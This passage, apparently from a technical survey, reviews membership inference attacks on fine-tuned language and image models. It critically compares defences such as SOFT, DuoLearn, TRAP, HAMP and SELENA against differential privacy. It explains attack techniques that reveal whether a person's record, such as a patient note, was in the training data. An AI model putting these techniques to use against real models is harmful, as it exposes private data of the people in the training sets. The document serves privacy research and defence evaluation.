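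The attack can depend heavily on having the exact pretrained checkpoint. On LLaDA, when Jun and No computed the score with closely related models instead of the true pretrained model, the average AUC fell from 0.902 to between 0.605 and 0.695. A company that fine-tunes its own unpublished model would therefore deny outsiders a very useful reference, which a developer who publishes a LoRA adapter for a public model can't do.

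Diffusion models fill in masked tokens in any order, so they offer another test of whether the way a model processes text matters. Jun and No fully fine-tuned two of them, LLaDA and Dream, on six kinds of text. Their attack had an average AUC of 0.902 on LLaDA and 0.942 on Dream. Both models still learn by raising the probability of the correct tokens, so these results are consistent with the objective mattering more than the architecture, though they don't prove it.

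A model can also reveal more than membership. In *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models*, Nemecek, Li and colleagues (2026) compared four models that treat DNA sequences as text: a small transformer with 12.9 million weights; DNABERT-2, which fills in masked sections; HyenaDNA, which is based on long convolutions; and Evo, which has 7 billion weights and another non-transformer design. They planted test sequences, called canaries, in the training data and repeated some more often than others. They then looked for memorisation by comparing perplexities, trying to extract the canaries and inferring membership.

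All four models showed measurable memorisation, but different tests revealed it in different architectures. A developer who runs only one kind of test can therefore underestimate the leakage. That is serious for genomic data, because people can't replace their genomes and share much of them with relatives. Nemecek and colleagues fine-tuned Evo with LoRA and the other three models in full, and the models also differed in size and pretraining, so their results don't show how much any one design choice contributed.

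## Changing the training text, the loss or the outputs

A developer can also keep the architecture and change the text a model trains on, the loss it minimises or the answers it gives. In published tests, some of these defences reduce attack success about as much as differential privacy does, with much less loss of quality. But researchers differed in how hard they tried to break the defence and how well they set up the differentially private model they compared it with.

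### Removing text before training

Deduplication deletes repeated passages from the training data. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel showed in 2022 that it reduces the risk of membership inference but does not eliminate it, according to *Tokens for Learning, Tokens for Unlearning* (Tran, Liu and Xiong, 2025). Deduplication can do little to protect a patient's note that occurs only once, and fine-tuning for several epochs trains the model on that note several times anyway.

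Developers can also replace names, phone numbers and other identifiers with placeholders, which limits what the model can disclose about a person. However, identifiers usually make up only a small part of a text, so the loss on the remaining tokens can still reveal whether the text was in the training data.

### Paraphrasing the most exposed texts

SOFT, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, rewrites texts instead of deleting them. The idea is that a model trained on a paraphrase won't have an unusually low loss on the original. It has four steps:

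1. Warm-up: train the pretrained model for one pass over the original texts.
2. Selection: compute the loss on every training text and on some held-out validation texts. Select each training text whose loss is below the validation average.
3. Paraphrasing: have a commercial model such as GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 rewrite the selected texts. By default, it keeps the first half of each text and rewrites the second.
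4. Fine-tuning: train for one epoch on the rewritten texts together with the unselected originals, then return to step 2.

The model is therefore trained on all of the original wording at least once, and on the first half of every text in every epoch. This choice is surprising because Zhang and colleagues also found that a single epoch of ordinary fine-tuning leaks a lot.

The selection rule has the same weakness as the plain loss attack. In the earlier example, the loss on the sentence about the rituximab infusion was 3.2 for the target model and 4.6 for the reference model. If the average validation loss were 2.5, SOFT would treat the sentence as safe and keep training on its exact words. An attacker with the reference model would still see that the sentence had become much easier to predict.

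Even so, SOFT made the attacks much less successful in tests. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 1,000 texts from each of six collections and ran ten attacks. Compared with full fine-tuning, SOFT lowered the average AUC from 0.819 to 0.540 and the average TPR at 1% FPR from 36.0% to 2.9%. On scientific papers, full fine-tuning lowered perplexity from 12.26 to 9.78, and SOFT lowered it to 10.49, about 70% of the improvement from full fine-tuning.

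These averages include several weak attacks and one that doesn't query the model at all. On a collection of general web pages, an attack that divides the target's loss by a reference model's loss still identified 9.3% of members at a 1% FPR, down from 89.6% without the defence. The reference was OpenLLaMA-7B, although the study allows the attacker to query the pretrained model itself. Jun and No found on LLaDA that the exact pretrained model was a much better reference than related models, so the remaining leakage may be larger than these attacks detected.

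### SOFT against DP-LoRA

Zhang and colleagues compared SOFT with DP-LoRA on a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, using the scientific papers. Their strongest attack on most of these models was an ensemble classifier that combines twelve measurements of a text, including its loss, how well it compresses and the comparison with a reference model.

| Model | Perplexity | AUC of plain loss | AUC of ensemble | Ensemble's TPR at 1% FPR |
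|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 13.19 | 0.501 | 0.544 | 4.1% |
| DP-LoRA, ε = 1 | 12.86 | 0.515 | 0.566 | 4.0% |
| DP-LoRA, ε = 10 | 12.65 | 0.543 | 0.554 | 2.5% |
| DP-LoRA, ε = 20 | 12.49 | 0.596 | 0.684 | 2.1% |
| DP-LoRA, ε = 100 | 11.66 | 0.656 | 0.735 | 4.7% |
| SOFT | 11.58 | 0.517 | 0.573 | 3.2% |

SOFT and DP-LoRA at ε = 100 have nearly the same perplexity, but the ensemble's AUC is 0.573 for SOFT and 0.735 for DP-LoRA. The ensemble's AUC is 0.544 on the model before fine-tuning, so most of SOFT's small excess over 0.5 probably doesn't come from fine-tuning.

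The TPR doesn't distinguish DP-LoRA from SOFT. Their figures have standard deviations of 1.5 and 1.0 percentage points, so the ranges overlap, and the pretrained model's 4.1% lies between the two figures. On this evidence, SOFT hides the average member better than DP-LoRA at ε = 100, but it may not hide the most exposed members any better.

An ε of 100 also allows the probability of an outcome to change by a factor of $e^{100}$, or about $10^{43}$. That guarantee rules out almost nothing, so this row in effect compares two heuristic defences. With ε = 10, the attacks performed about as well as they did on the pretrained model, but DP-LoRA reduced the loss only about a third as much as SOFT did.

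SOFT was also cheaper to run. It added 16% to the computing time, against 67% for DP-LoRA at ε = 1.

### Attackers who know about the paraphrasing

An attacker who knows that a developer used SOFT can write their own paraphrases. Zhang and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.2-3B and the scientific papers, using the ensemble attack each time.

| Defence and attacker | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
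| No defence | 0.807 | 25.8% |
| SOFT, attacker unaware of it | 0.568 | 3.3% |
| SOFT, attacker combines scores from several of his own paraphrases | 0.595 | 14.9% |
| SOFT, attacker knows all the paraphraser's settings | 0.575 | 13.6% |
| SOFT, attacker tries only texts that SOFT left unchanged | 0.651 | 8.6% |

When the attacker paraphrases, the TPR at a 1% false positive rate rises from 3.3% to 14.9%, so Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the defence's performance "remains unaffected" is roughly true of the AUC but not of the TPR. Among 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, the attacker correctly identifies about 149 members instead of 33, while still wrongly flagging only 10 non-members. That is more than half the TPR the ensemble achieves with no defence.

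The ensemble was also weaker than a simpler attack. On the same undefended model, dividing the target model's loss by the reference model's loss identified 89.2% of members at 1% FPR, more than three times as many as the ensemble. An adapted version of that attack might do better than 14.9%.

The attack on unchanged texts had the highest AUC of the three adaptive attacks. This fits the weakness in the selection rule, because SOFT does not paraphrase texts it classifies as safe.

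### A stronger attack that SOFT survived

*Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack based on short stretches of a text. Fine-tuning makes some words, such as the subject's technical terms, much easier to predict in both members and non-members. In one experiment the average loss per token fell by 0.393 for members and 0.331 for non-members, so most of the fall was unrelated to membership. A few very large changes can also dominate a text's average.

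The attack therefore holds a vote. It slides windows of several sizes across the text, and a window votes "member" if the target model's total loss inside it is lower than the reference model's. If $\ell^{\theta}_j$ and $\ell^{\phi}_j$ are the two models' losses on token $j$, and $W$ is the set of window sizes, the score is

$$s_{\text{window}}(x) = \frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{w \in W}\frac{1}{n-w+1}\;\#\left\{i : \sum_{j=i}^{i+w-1}\big(\ell^{\phi}_j - \ell^{\theta}_j\big) > 0\right\}.$$

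An extreme token can now change only the votes of the windows that contain it. The attack's AUC averaged 0.839 over eleven datasets, compared with 0.754 for the best of thirteen earlier attacks.

Chen and colleagues then tried it on defended versions of Pythia-2.8B, fine-tuned on 10,000 synthetic lessons in the style of Khan Academy, an educational website. They used the exact pretrained model as the reference.

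| Training | Perplexity | AUC of loss ratio | AUC of window attack | Window attack's TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 3.49 | 0.703 | 0.837 | 14.6% |
| DP-SGD, ε = 8 | 3.85 | 0.642 | 0.751 | 7.8% |
| DP-SGD, ε = 4 | 4.68 | 0.591 | 0.674 | 4.2% |
| DP-SGD, ε = 1 | 4.77 | 0.524 | 0.561 | 1.9% |
| SOFT | 3.48 | 0.494 | 0.494 | 1.2% |

With SOFT, an attack invented later did no better than guessing, and perplexity did not get worse. This is better evidence for SOFT than another test with old attacks. But Chen and colleagues don't describe adapting the attack to SOFT, and six of the seven authors had also worked on SOFT.

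The result is also hard to square with the settings. Chen and colleagues give a selection ratio of 0.3 and a paraphrase ratio of 0.5. If SOFT therefore rewrote half of each text in 30% of the dataset, the model trained on the other 70% unchanged. The AUC is an average over members. Even if the 30% had all been perfectly detectable before the defence, the rest must have averaged at least

$$\frac{0.837 - 0.3}{0.7} \approx 0.767.$$

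If the 70% of texts that were not paraphrased stayed as exposed as before, and the attack did no better than chance on the other 30%, the overall AUC would be at least $0.7 \times 0.767 + 0.3 \times 0.5 \approx 0.69$, not 0.494. The ratio may mean something else, or paraphrasing some texts may make a model memorise the others less. Independently repeating this test would be more useful than testing another dataset.

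### What a paraphrase leaves in place

Paraphrasing the training text hides its original wording. For example, "The rash returned after her third rituximab infusion" might become "After the third infusion of rituximab, her rash came back", and a model trained on the second sentence is less likely to give the first an unusually high probability. But the paraphrase still contains the drug, the symptom and the number of infusions, and changing these details would make the medical record inaccurate. Other details, such as phone numbers, can't be paraphrased at all.

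An attacker who wants to know whether a patient's information was in the training data, not whether a particular sentence was, can look for that information in any wording. This is why scoring several paraphrases helped attackers against SOFT. Exact wording also mattered little in the attack on Llemr.

Using another company's model to paraphrase the training text raises a different privacy problem. A hospital that sends its notes to GPT-4 or Claude discloses them before training starts. A contract may permit that, but many organisations fine-tune their own models to avoid sharing their data.

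Running an open paraphraser on the hospital's own computers solves this but weakens the defence. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the commercial models with BART, an older open model, the ensemble attack's TPR at 1% FPR rose from 3.3% to 12.9%, and the loss-ratio attack's rose from 2.1% to 14.5%. They call the protection comparable, and the ensemble's AUC was about the same (0.555 instead of 0.568). A small, low-quality paraphraser did worse, with TPRs of about 21% for both attacks.

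### Learning some tokens and unlearning others

DuoLearn, the method of Tran and colleagues, leaves the text alone and changes the loss. It starts by training a reference model on other texts from the same source. During fine-tuning, it gives each token a score equal to the target model's loss minus the reference model's:

$$s(x_i) = \log p_\phi(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}) - \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

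A high score marks a token that the target still finds hard. A negative score means that the target predicts the token better than the reference does, which is the signal that a reference-based attack looks for. In each batch, DuoLearn treats the 60% of tokens with the highest scores as hard, and up to 20% with the lowest scores as memorised, provided that those scores aren't positive. It then minimises

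$$\mathcal{L} = \ell_\theta(\text{hard tokens}) - \alpha\,\ell_\theta(\text{memorised tokens}),$$

with α = 0.8 in the main tests. The minus sign makes training raise the loss on memorised tokens.

Suppose a batch had only these five tokens, with invented losses:

| Token | Target loss | Reference loss | Score | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rash | 2.9 | 2.8 | 0.1 | Learn |
| returned | 2.2 | 2.0 | 0.2 | Learn |
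| third | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | Learn |
| rituximab | 4.0 | 7.5 | −3.5 | Unlearn |
| infusion | 0.8 | 1.1 | −0.3 | Ignore |

The average loss on the hard tokens is 2.0, so the combined loss is $2.0 - 0.8 \times 4.0 = -1.2$. The next update makes the three hard tokens more probable and "rituximab" less probable. Once the target model's loss on "rituximab" exceeds the reference model's loss of 7.5, the score turns positive and the unlearning stops.

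The reference model is essential. When Tran and colleagues selected tokens by the target model's loss alone, perplexity on new text rose during training. Attacks still failed when they used the pretrained model as the reference, but quality suffered considerably. A developer therefore needs extra data similar to the private data to train the reference model, though a thousand texts worked almost as well as three thousand.

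Tran and colleagues tested DuoLearn on GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2, with 3,000 training texts. The table shows the results for Llama-2 7B on Wikipedia articles. Every fine-tuned version in the table used LoRA.

| Training | Perplexity | AUC of reference attack | AUC if the attacker may reverse the score | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.01 | 0.491 | 0.509 | 1.6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.83 | 0.936 | 0.936 | 17.0% |
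| Goldfish loss | 3.84 | 0.929 | 0.929 | 19.8% |
| DP-SGD, ε = 8 | 4.49 | 0.516 | 0.516 | 1.4% |
| DuoLearn | 4.01 | 0.440 | 0.560 | 0.2% |

DuoLearn achieved about 93% of the reduction in loss that ordinary fine-tuning gives, and DP-SGD about 74%. This is a clear advantage.

The claim that DuoLearn also protects slightly better than DP-SGD is much weaker. An AUC below 0.5 means that members tend to score lower than non-members. An attacker could discover this by training their own DuoLearn model, then label low-scoring texts as members, which would turn the AUC of 0.440 into 0.560. Measured that way, DP-SGD protected better in this test.

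Sampling error could account for some of the difference. The published TPRs are all multiples of 0.2%, which suggests 500 members and 500 non-members. With samples of that size, chance can move an AUC by about 0.036 in either direction, so 0.516 is consistent with guessing and 0.440 probably isn't. But the member and non-member texts may also differ a little. The plain loss attack had an AUC of 0.458 both on the DuoLearn model and on Llama-2 before fine-tuning, so a departure from 0.5 doesn't always come from training.

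In all six combinations of model and dataset, the reference attack's AUC was below 0.5 with DuoLearn and above 0.5 with DP-SGD. An attacker can reverse the predictions of an attack whose AUC is below 0.5, so protection depends on how close the AUC is to 0.5. DuoLearn was closer in three combinations and DP-SGD in the other three. The two defences therefore protected about equally well against this attack, but DuoLearn kept more of the model's quality.

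Tran and colleagues also tested Precurious, an attack in which the attacker supplies the model that the victim fine-tunes and uses that same model as a reference. For GPT-2 fine-tuned on news articles, the attack's AUC was 0.911 without a defence, 0.533 with DP-SGD and 0.499 with DuoLearn.

This attacker has an excellent reference but still doesn't exploit the way DuoLearn works. All the attacks reduce a text to one figure. DuoLearn can bring that figure back to normal by raising the loss on some tokens while it stays low on others, which might leave a recognisable pattern in the losses across the text. The learned attack of Ilić and colleagues uses 154 numbers for every token, so it would be a natural way to look for this pattern.

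### Why Goldfish loss stops copying but not detection

Goldfish loss, which Hans and colleagues introduced in 2024, omits a pseudorandom subset of tokens from the training loss. The version Tran and colleagues tested omits the same quarter of a text's tokens in every epoch, so the model is never directly trained to predict them.

If a model has perfectly learned the 75 trained tokens in a 100-token passage and has an even chance of guessing each of the other 25 correctly, it will reproduce the whole passage with probability $0.5^{25}$, or about one in 34 million. A single wrong guess makes the copy inexact and may also change the text that follows.

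A membership attack can work without an unbroken copy of the text. The attacker supplies the correct text, so the model sees the right preceding tokens, and the loss on members is still lower at three quarters of the positions. Even if training didn't lower the loss on the omitted tokens at all, the average difference in loss between members and non-members would shrink by only a quarter.

In practice, tokens seem to benefit from unlearning even when DuoLearn has not first selected them for learning. It selected some of these tokens for unlearning throughout training. Tran and colleagues infer that a model can memorise a token through its connections with the tokens around it.

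This explains why the AUC for Llama-2 on Wikipedia fell only from 0.936 to 0.929. In a test on GPT-2, raising the omitted share to half helped only slightly and made some of the other attacks more successful. Goldfish loss can still be useful to a developer who is concerned about a model reciting copyrighted pages.

### Penalising an advantage over a reference model

*TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also compares the target with a reference, but it doesn't discard any tokens. It splits the private data at random into two halves, trains the reference model normally on one half and then trains the target on the other. Patterns that occur in both halves help both models equally. If the target predicts a token much better than the reference does, it has probably learned something specific to its own records.

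For each token, TRAP adds a penalty to the usual loss:

$$-\log p_\theta(x_i) + w\,\max\Big\{0,\; \log p_\theta(x_i) - \log p_\phi(x_i) - \tau\Big\},$$

where every probability depends on the preceding tokens. The threshold τ is normally zero. Below it, training proceeds as usual. Above it, the token's gradient is multiplied by $1 - w$, so a weight of 0.8 leaves a fifth of the usual push, a weight of 1 removes it, and a larger weight reverses it. In the example above, the target is ahead by 3.5 on "rituximab" and by 0.3 on "infusion", so the penalty would apply to those two tokens only.

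If no token in a span of length $L$ exceeds the threshold, the target gives the span at most $e^{L\tau}$ times the probability that the reference does. This bound is much weaker than differential privacy, although the inequality looks similar. It applies to one trained model, one span and one reference, and the penalty only encourages training to satisfy it. It also doesn't limit how far the target's probability can fall below the reference's, which an attacker can exploit by reversing the score. Unlike Tran and colleagues, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues allow for that reversal in all their measurements.

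They measured leakage on sensitive spans, such as an email address in a student's essay or the diagnosis attached to a patient identifier, using the most successful of four scores. They compared TRAP with differential privacy, LoRA, Goldfish loss and about a dozen other changes to training. Most of the others, including dropout and weight decay, hardly reduced the leakage. Differential privacy reduced it to the level of an untrained model but lost most of the benefit of fine-tuning. TRAP removed most of the leakage and lost little of that benefit. On the essays, TRAP combined with LoRA did best.

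Ustaomeroglu and colleagues included a small, difficult group in an easy dataset. Of 2,000 job-applicant files, 20 ended with a question about the applicant's favourite number, a random four-digit figure that appeared nowhere in the file, so the model could learn the answers only by memorising them. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model memorised them almost perfectly, even though the researchers stopped training when validation loss was lowest. Results on the other 99% of the files kept improving for several more epochs, during which the model could continue memorising the 20 numbers. TRAP brought the leakage close to the untrained level and raised the loss by only a few thousandths.

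In that experiment, stopping training at the lowest validation loss removed much of the memorisation overall, and a smaller learning rate and a larger dataset also helped. But validation loss is an average, so it gives developers who rely on early stopping the least information about unusual records.

The evidence for TRAP has limits. The 20 numbers are the only members in that test, and the clinical comparison also had only 20 member spans. With so few members, chance alone can move an AUC by about 0.13. The comparison did not include SOFT or DuoLearn, and Ustaomeroglu and colleagues did not test an attacker who adapts to the defence or one who trains many reference models, as LiRA does.

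The method also trains the released model on only half the data, though it still beat the other defences when they used all the data. The developer must keep the reference model secret because it was trained on the other half without protection.

### Changing the answers

Output-side defences change what users can learn from a trained model without changing its weights. For example, a service may round or withhold probabilities, instruct the model not to discuss its training data, or filter answers that resemble a training text. Anyone who has the weights can leave out the instruction or the filter.

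Even behind an API, an instruction mainly affects the text that the model writes. If the service still returns token probabilities, an attacker can compute the loss on a text without asking the model about it. A filter's refusal can also reveal a match. If a service blocks the exact words of one patient's note but answers questions about similar invented notes, an attacker can take the refusal as evidence of membership.

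Ensembles such as SELENA change the answers more deeply, because only sub-models that did not train on the queried text respond. Tang and colleagues proposed this kind of defence in 2022, but Tran and colleagues consider it too computationally demanding for language models. A paraphrase of a training text may also get past the defence if the service has to recognise the text to choose which sub-models respond.

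Some services put worked examples, called demonstrations, in the prompt to show the model how to answer. A developer can generate these from private records with differential privacy. The guarantee then covers those records but not the model's training texts, because the private procedure never processed the training texts. Attacks on the training texts might succeed less often with the new prompt, but that protection would be heuristic.

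### How fair the comparisons are to differential privacy

The experiments used very little data. SOFT's comparison had 1,000 training texts and DuoLearn's had 3,000. Each case in TRAP's clinical data has one diagnosis, so its 20 member spans suggest about 20 training cases. With 100,000 texts instead of 1,000 and proportionally larger batches, the noise in the average gradient would be a hundredth as large at the same ε.

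Small datasets are common in practice, and these results apply to a clinic with 1,000 notes, but much less to a company with a million support messages. With more records, ordinary fine-tuning also memorises less of each one, so both sides of the comparison would change.

The private models may also have had poor settings. Zhang and colleagues give no δ, clipping norm or learning rate for DP-LoRA. They compare it with SOFT, which normally trains all the weights, and don't show LoRA without noise on the same model. Some of DP-LoRA's loss in quality may therefore come from the adapter rather than from differential privacy.

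For GPT-2, Tran and colleagues used batches of 96 with DP-SGD and trained for 10 epochs, half as many as with DuoLearn. Private training usually benefits from much larger batches. By the approximation given earlier, putting all 3,000 texts in every batch would nearly halve the noise in the average gradient for the same ε and number of steps, but would take about 31 times as much computation.

The perplexities that Chen and colleagues report for DP-SGD also look uneven. Lowering ε from 8 to 4 raised perplexity by 0.83, but lowering it from 4 to 1 raised it by only 0.09. Better tuning at ε = 4 might have removed much of the apparent loss in performance. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compared defences more carefully, using two private optimisers and a range of privacy budgets, and differential privacy still performed poorly. Their result is the best evidence that tuning alone wouldn't close the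 gap on small datasets.

None of the four studies ran RMIA or the full version of LiRA. A stronger attack could raise the measured leakage for every defence in these tables, but only differential privacy limits how far it could rise.

However, that limit is often loose at the values of ε in these tests. At ε = 8, the (ε, δ) pair alone rules out almost nothing at a 1% FPR. The tighter Gaussian curve may not be accurate here, because Tran and colleagues' small batches correspond to a noise multiplier well below the 2 that Gomez and colleagues require. Most of the protection measured at ε = 8 is therefore supported only by experiment, as it is for DuoLearn. A developer who wants the proof itself to rule out confident claims of membership needs a much smaller ε, and with a few thousand training texts, private training loses the most quality at such small values.

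## Testing heuristic defences with attacks designed for them

In 2024 Michael Aerni, Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr retested five heuristic defences in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, adapting the attack to the defence where a standard one seemed too weak. They used only image classifiers, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The leakage figures therefore don't carry over to text, but the criticisms of how researchers test defences mostly do.

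Aerni and colleagues criticised tests of heuristic defences for three reasons. Most tests average an attack's success over a whole dataset, which hides the risk to the most vulnerable people. Many use an attack that is outdated or isn't adapted to the defence. And designers who compare their defence with differential privacy usually pick a weak version of DP-SGD. None of the five original evaluations included a DP-SGD model with more than 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, although DP-SGD can exceed 91% with good tuning and very little noise.

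### How an average hides one person

The "name and shame" mechanism described earlier publishes one bit that reveals whether a chosen person's record is in the training data. Suppose a standard test uses 25,000 members and 25,000 non-members, and the chosen person is a patient whose record is in the data. The attacker reads the bit, flags the patient as a member and guesses about everyone else. At a 0.1% FPR, the attacker flags 25 non-members and about 26 members: the patient, plus 25 others by chance. The attack's TPR is therefore 0.104%, compared with 0.1% for pure guessing.

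With 500,000 members and as many non-members, the TPR falls to 0.1002%, although the patient still has no privacy. Reporting the TPR at a low FPR instead of the AUC doesn't solve this, because both are averages over the dataset.

The same problem occurs in real models, in a milder form. Aerni and colleagues obtained 20,000 undefended classifiers, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. They used 64 of them as reference models for LiRA and attacked the rest. LiRA identified 4% of members at a 0.1% FPR when they counted over all the images, as is usual.

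They then counted separately for each image. Nearly 10,000 of the attacked models had trained on any given image, and about as many had not. For each image, they set a threshold that wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of the models trained without that image, or about ten. For the most exposed image, LiRA flagged 99.9% of the models that had trained on it.

Few images were this exposed. Even across the 500 most exposed images, the TPR was only 63%. Some of the worst cases had wrong labels, such as people labelled "truck". Others were ambiguous or odd, such as a bird on a car, a boat on land or an aeroplane without wings.

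### Canaries in place of the most exposed record

Measuring a 0.1% false positive rate for a single record takes thousands of training runs, because a false positive should occur only once in a thousand tries. Training 20,000 models for every defence is impractical, so Aerni and colleagues planted 500 canaries, chosen to be about as exposed as the worst real record, and measured the attack on those alone.

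For each defence they trained 64 models. Every model trained on the same 49,500 ordinary images, and each canary was added to the training data of exactly half the models, chosen at random. Each model was the target once, with the other 63 as LiRA's reference models. This gave 64 × 500 = 32,000 guesses, half of them about non-members, so a 0.1% FPR corresponds to 16 non-members wrongly identified as members.

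The canaries must not make one another less exposed. If all 500 were boats on land, the model would learn that boats can be on land, and no single picture would stand out. Random wrong labels avoid this because they contain no pattern to learn. On undefended models, 500 mislabelled images gave nearly the same trade-off between TPR and FPR as the most exposed real image, and required 64 models instead of 20,000.

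The canaries are artificial records, and critics could say they were chosen to make a defence look bad. Aerni and colleagues argue that practical datasets do contain label errors and oddities, and that they avoided the fully adversarial data that auditors of differential privacy sometimes use. However, they checked the match with a real image only for undefended models. Under a particular defence, the canaries may be more or less exposed than the most exposed real record. Someone with a very ordinary record may face a much smaller risk than the canary figures suggest.

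### What the new tests found

Aerni and colleagues reimplemented each defence and, if it had adjustable privacy settings, chose the most private ones that kept accuracy at 88% or more. For HAMP, they had to try stronger settings than its designers had used. The TPRs below are at a 0.1% FPR, and the accuracies are those of the models in the canary tests.

| Training method | Test accuracy | TPR on ordinary images, standard LiRA | TPR on canaries, adapted test |
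|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.1% | 13.4% | 100.0% |
| HAMP | 88.0% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| RelaxLoss | 88.6% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| SELENA | 92.9% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
| Data-free distillation | 91.8% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| Self-supervised (SimCLR) | 88.1% | 5.8% | 40.6% |
| Self-supervised (MoCo) | 88.4% | 2.0% | 65.0% |
| DP-SGD, medium accuracy | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| DP-SGD, high accuracy | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
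| DP-SGD, very high accuracy | 91.8% | 4.8% | 63.2% |

The undefended models here are not the 20,000 described above, so their figure for ordinary images differs from the earlier 4%.

When the average loss of a batch drops below a target, RelaxLoss raises it in the next training step. This controls only the average, so a model can still fit one unusual record closely. That may be why the canaries were so easy to detect.

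In data-free distillation, a teacher model trains on the private images, a generator produces synthetic ones, and a student learns to copy the teacher's answers on the synthetic images. The student never trains on a private image, and some researchers have argued that the method protects privacy because the synthetic images look little like the private ones. It leaked less than any other heuristic defence in the table on ordinary images, but only RelaxLoss leaked more on canaries. Aerni and colleagues did not work out how the canaries' wrong labels reached the student.

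Self-supervised learning is included to show how a test designed for ordinary classifiers can miss a privacy leak, although it isn't really a privacy defence. An encoder first learns, without labels, to give similar representations to altered copies of the same image. A simple classifier then learns the labels from those representations. Most of the memorisation happens in the encoder, so an attack on the classifier's loss hardly detects it.

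The adapted attack makes two randomly altered copies of an image and measures how similar their representations are, since they should be more similar for a member. For MoCo, one of the two methods tested, this raised the TPR on ordinary images from 2.0% to 23.6% when the attacker had the encoder, and from 2.0% to 3.6% when the attacker had only the classifier's outputs.

Mislabelled canaries would have revealed nothing more, because an encoder that ignores labels can't memorise a wrong one. Photographs from ImageNet, a different image collection, worked much better and raised the TPR to 65.0%. Each defence therefore needs its own canaries, but Aerni and colleagues say nobody yet has a systematic way to find the best ones.

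### HAMP and label-only attacks

Chen and Pattabiraman's *Overconfidence is a Dangerous Thing* (2023) introduced HAMP, a defence based on the premise that all membership inference attacks detect a model's excessive confidence on its training examples. HAMP trains the model on softened labels, which give the correct class a probability much lower than 100%, and penalises confident predictions.

HAMP also changes the scores that the finished model outputs. Suppose a classifier gives a picture 97% for "cat", 2% for "dog" and 1% for "frog". HAMP replaces these with the model's scores for a randomly generated image, say 40%, 33% and 27%, assigned in the same order. The answer is still "cat", but the user can't tell how confident the model was. Hiding scores this way is called confidence masking.

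In Chen and Pattabiraman's own tests on five datasets, HAMP reduced the attacks' TPR at 0.1% FPR by 94% and lowered accuracy by 0.46% on average. They compared HAMP with DP-SGD at ε = 4. Their attackers knew about the defence, and some used only the predicted labels.

LiRA needs the confidence scores, so a low TPR against HAMP is partly due to noise in those scores. Aerni and colleagues instead used only the predicted class, which HAMP must preserve to stay accurate. They shifted or mirrored each image to make 18 versions and recorded whether the model gave each one the label from the dataset. A small classifier, fitted to the reference models, then inferred membership from the 18 results.

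If a picture of a dog is labelled "cat", a model that memorised the picture might answer "cat" for 15 of the 18 versions, while a model that never trained on it might do so for one. Masking the scores does not hide this difference.

On ordinary images, the label-only attack had almost three times LiRA's TPR of 2.1%. On mislabelled canaries, its TPR was 28.5%, more than ten percentage points above LiRA's. So most of the change from the original figure came from measuring on canaries, and a smaller part came from adapting the attack.

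The new attack undid only part of the masking. When Aerni and colleagues switched the masking off and ran LiRA on the real scores, the canaries' TPR was more than twice as high as with the new attack. They suspect that a more computationally intensive label-only attack could reach the same TPR. HAMP still protected the canaries better than any other heuristic defence they tried.

### SELENA and near-duplicates

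Unlike most heuristic defences, SELENA comes with a partial proof. Tang, Mahloujifar and colleagues designed it with two stages in *Mitigating Membership Inference Attacks by Self-Distillation Through a Novel Ensemble Architecture* (2021).

The first stage, Split-AI, trains 25 sub-models and excludes each record from the training data of ten of them. If a query matches a training record, Split-AI averages the answers of the ten sub-models that didn't train on it. For any other query, it picks a training record at random and uses the ten sub-models that didn't train on that record.

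In the second stage, the developer trains a new student model on all the records, using Split-AI's averaged scores instead of the true labels. Releasing only the student avoids running ten sub-models for every query and stops attackers from querying Split-AI directly.

The proof is about an attacker who queries Split-AI once, on the exact record he is interested in. Whether or not that record was in the training data, the answer comes from ten sub-models that never trained on it, and Tang and colleagues show that the answers have the same distribution in both cases. The attacker is therefore right exactly half the time. For the student they prove a weaker limit,

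$$\Pr[\text{correct guess}] \le 0.5 + \alpha + \beta,$$

which holds if distillation changes the distribution of answers by at most $\alpha$ for all but a share $\beta$ of the records.

They also tested SELENA with label-only attacks and with attacks tailored to it. No attack exceeded 58.3% accuracy on any of three datasets, and SELENA lowered the model's own accuracy by at most 3.9 percentage points.

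The gap in the proof is that one record can leak through another. Take a small version with five sub-models, where each record is left out of two:

| Record | Sub-models that train on it | Sub-models that label it for the student |
|---|---|---|
| A, a bird wrongly labelled "airplane" | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5 |
| B, a nearly identical bird with the correct label | 1, 4, 5 | 2, 3 |

Sub-models 2 and 3 label B for the student. Both trained on A, so both may answer "airplane", and the student would then learn A's wrong label through B. No sub-model that trained on A answered a query about A, so Split-AI followed its rule. With 25 sub-models, on average six of the ten that label B would have trained on A.

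Tang and colleagues had conceded that their proof didn't cover this case, in which an attacker queries several related records, but they argued that such records are too rare to matter. Among 50,000 training images, they found only six with a differently labelled neighbour within the smallest distance they considered.

The rarity of such cases does not help a person who appears in one of those six images. Aerni and colleagues also found such pairs in CIFAR-10 by comparing images with a neural network instead of pixel by pixel. One included a bird labelled "airplane" that closely resembled another bird, and another included a hairless cat that looked like a small dog.

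They then planted 250 mislabelled canaries, each with a correctly labelled duplicate that had a 50% chance of being in the training data. LiRA's TPR was 52.7%, compared with 13.8% for mislabelled canaries without planted duplicates. The attack works when the duplicate is also in the training data, so the TPR in this test could hardly have been much above 50%.

In a harsher version, every model's training data contained a copy of each canary with the same wrong label, and the TPR rose to 99.7%. Aerni and colleagues admit this is less realistic. They found no pair in CIFAR-10 in which both images had wrong labels, and an attacker might have to plant the copies.

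### DP-SGD as a heuristic defence

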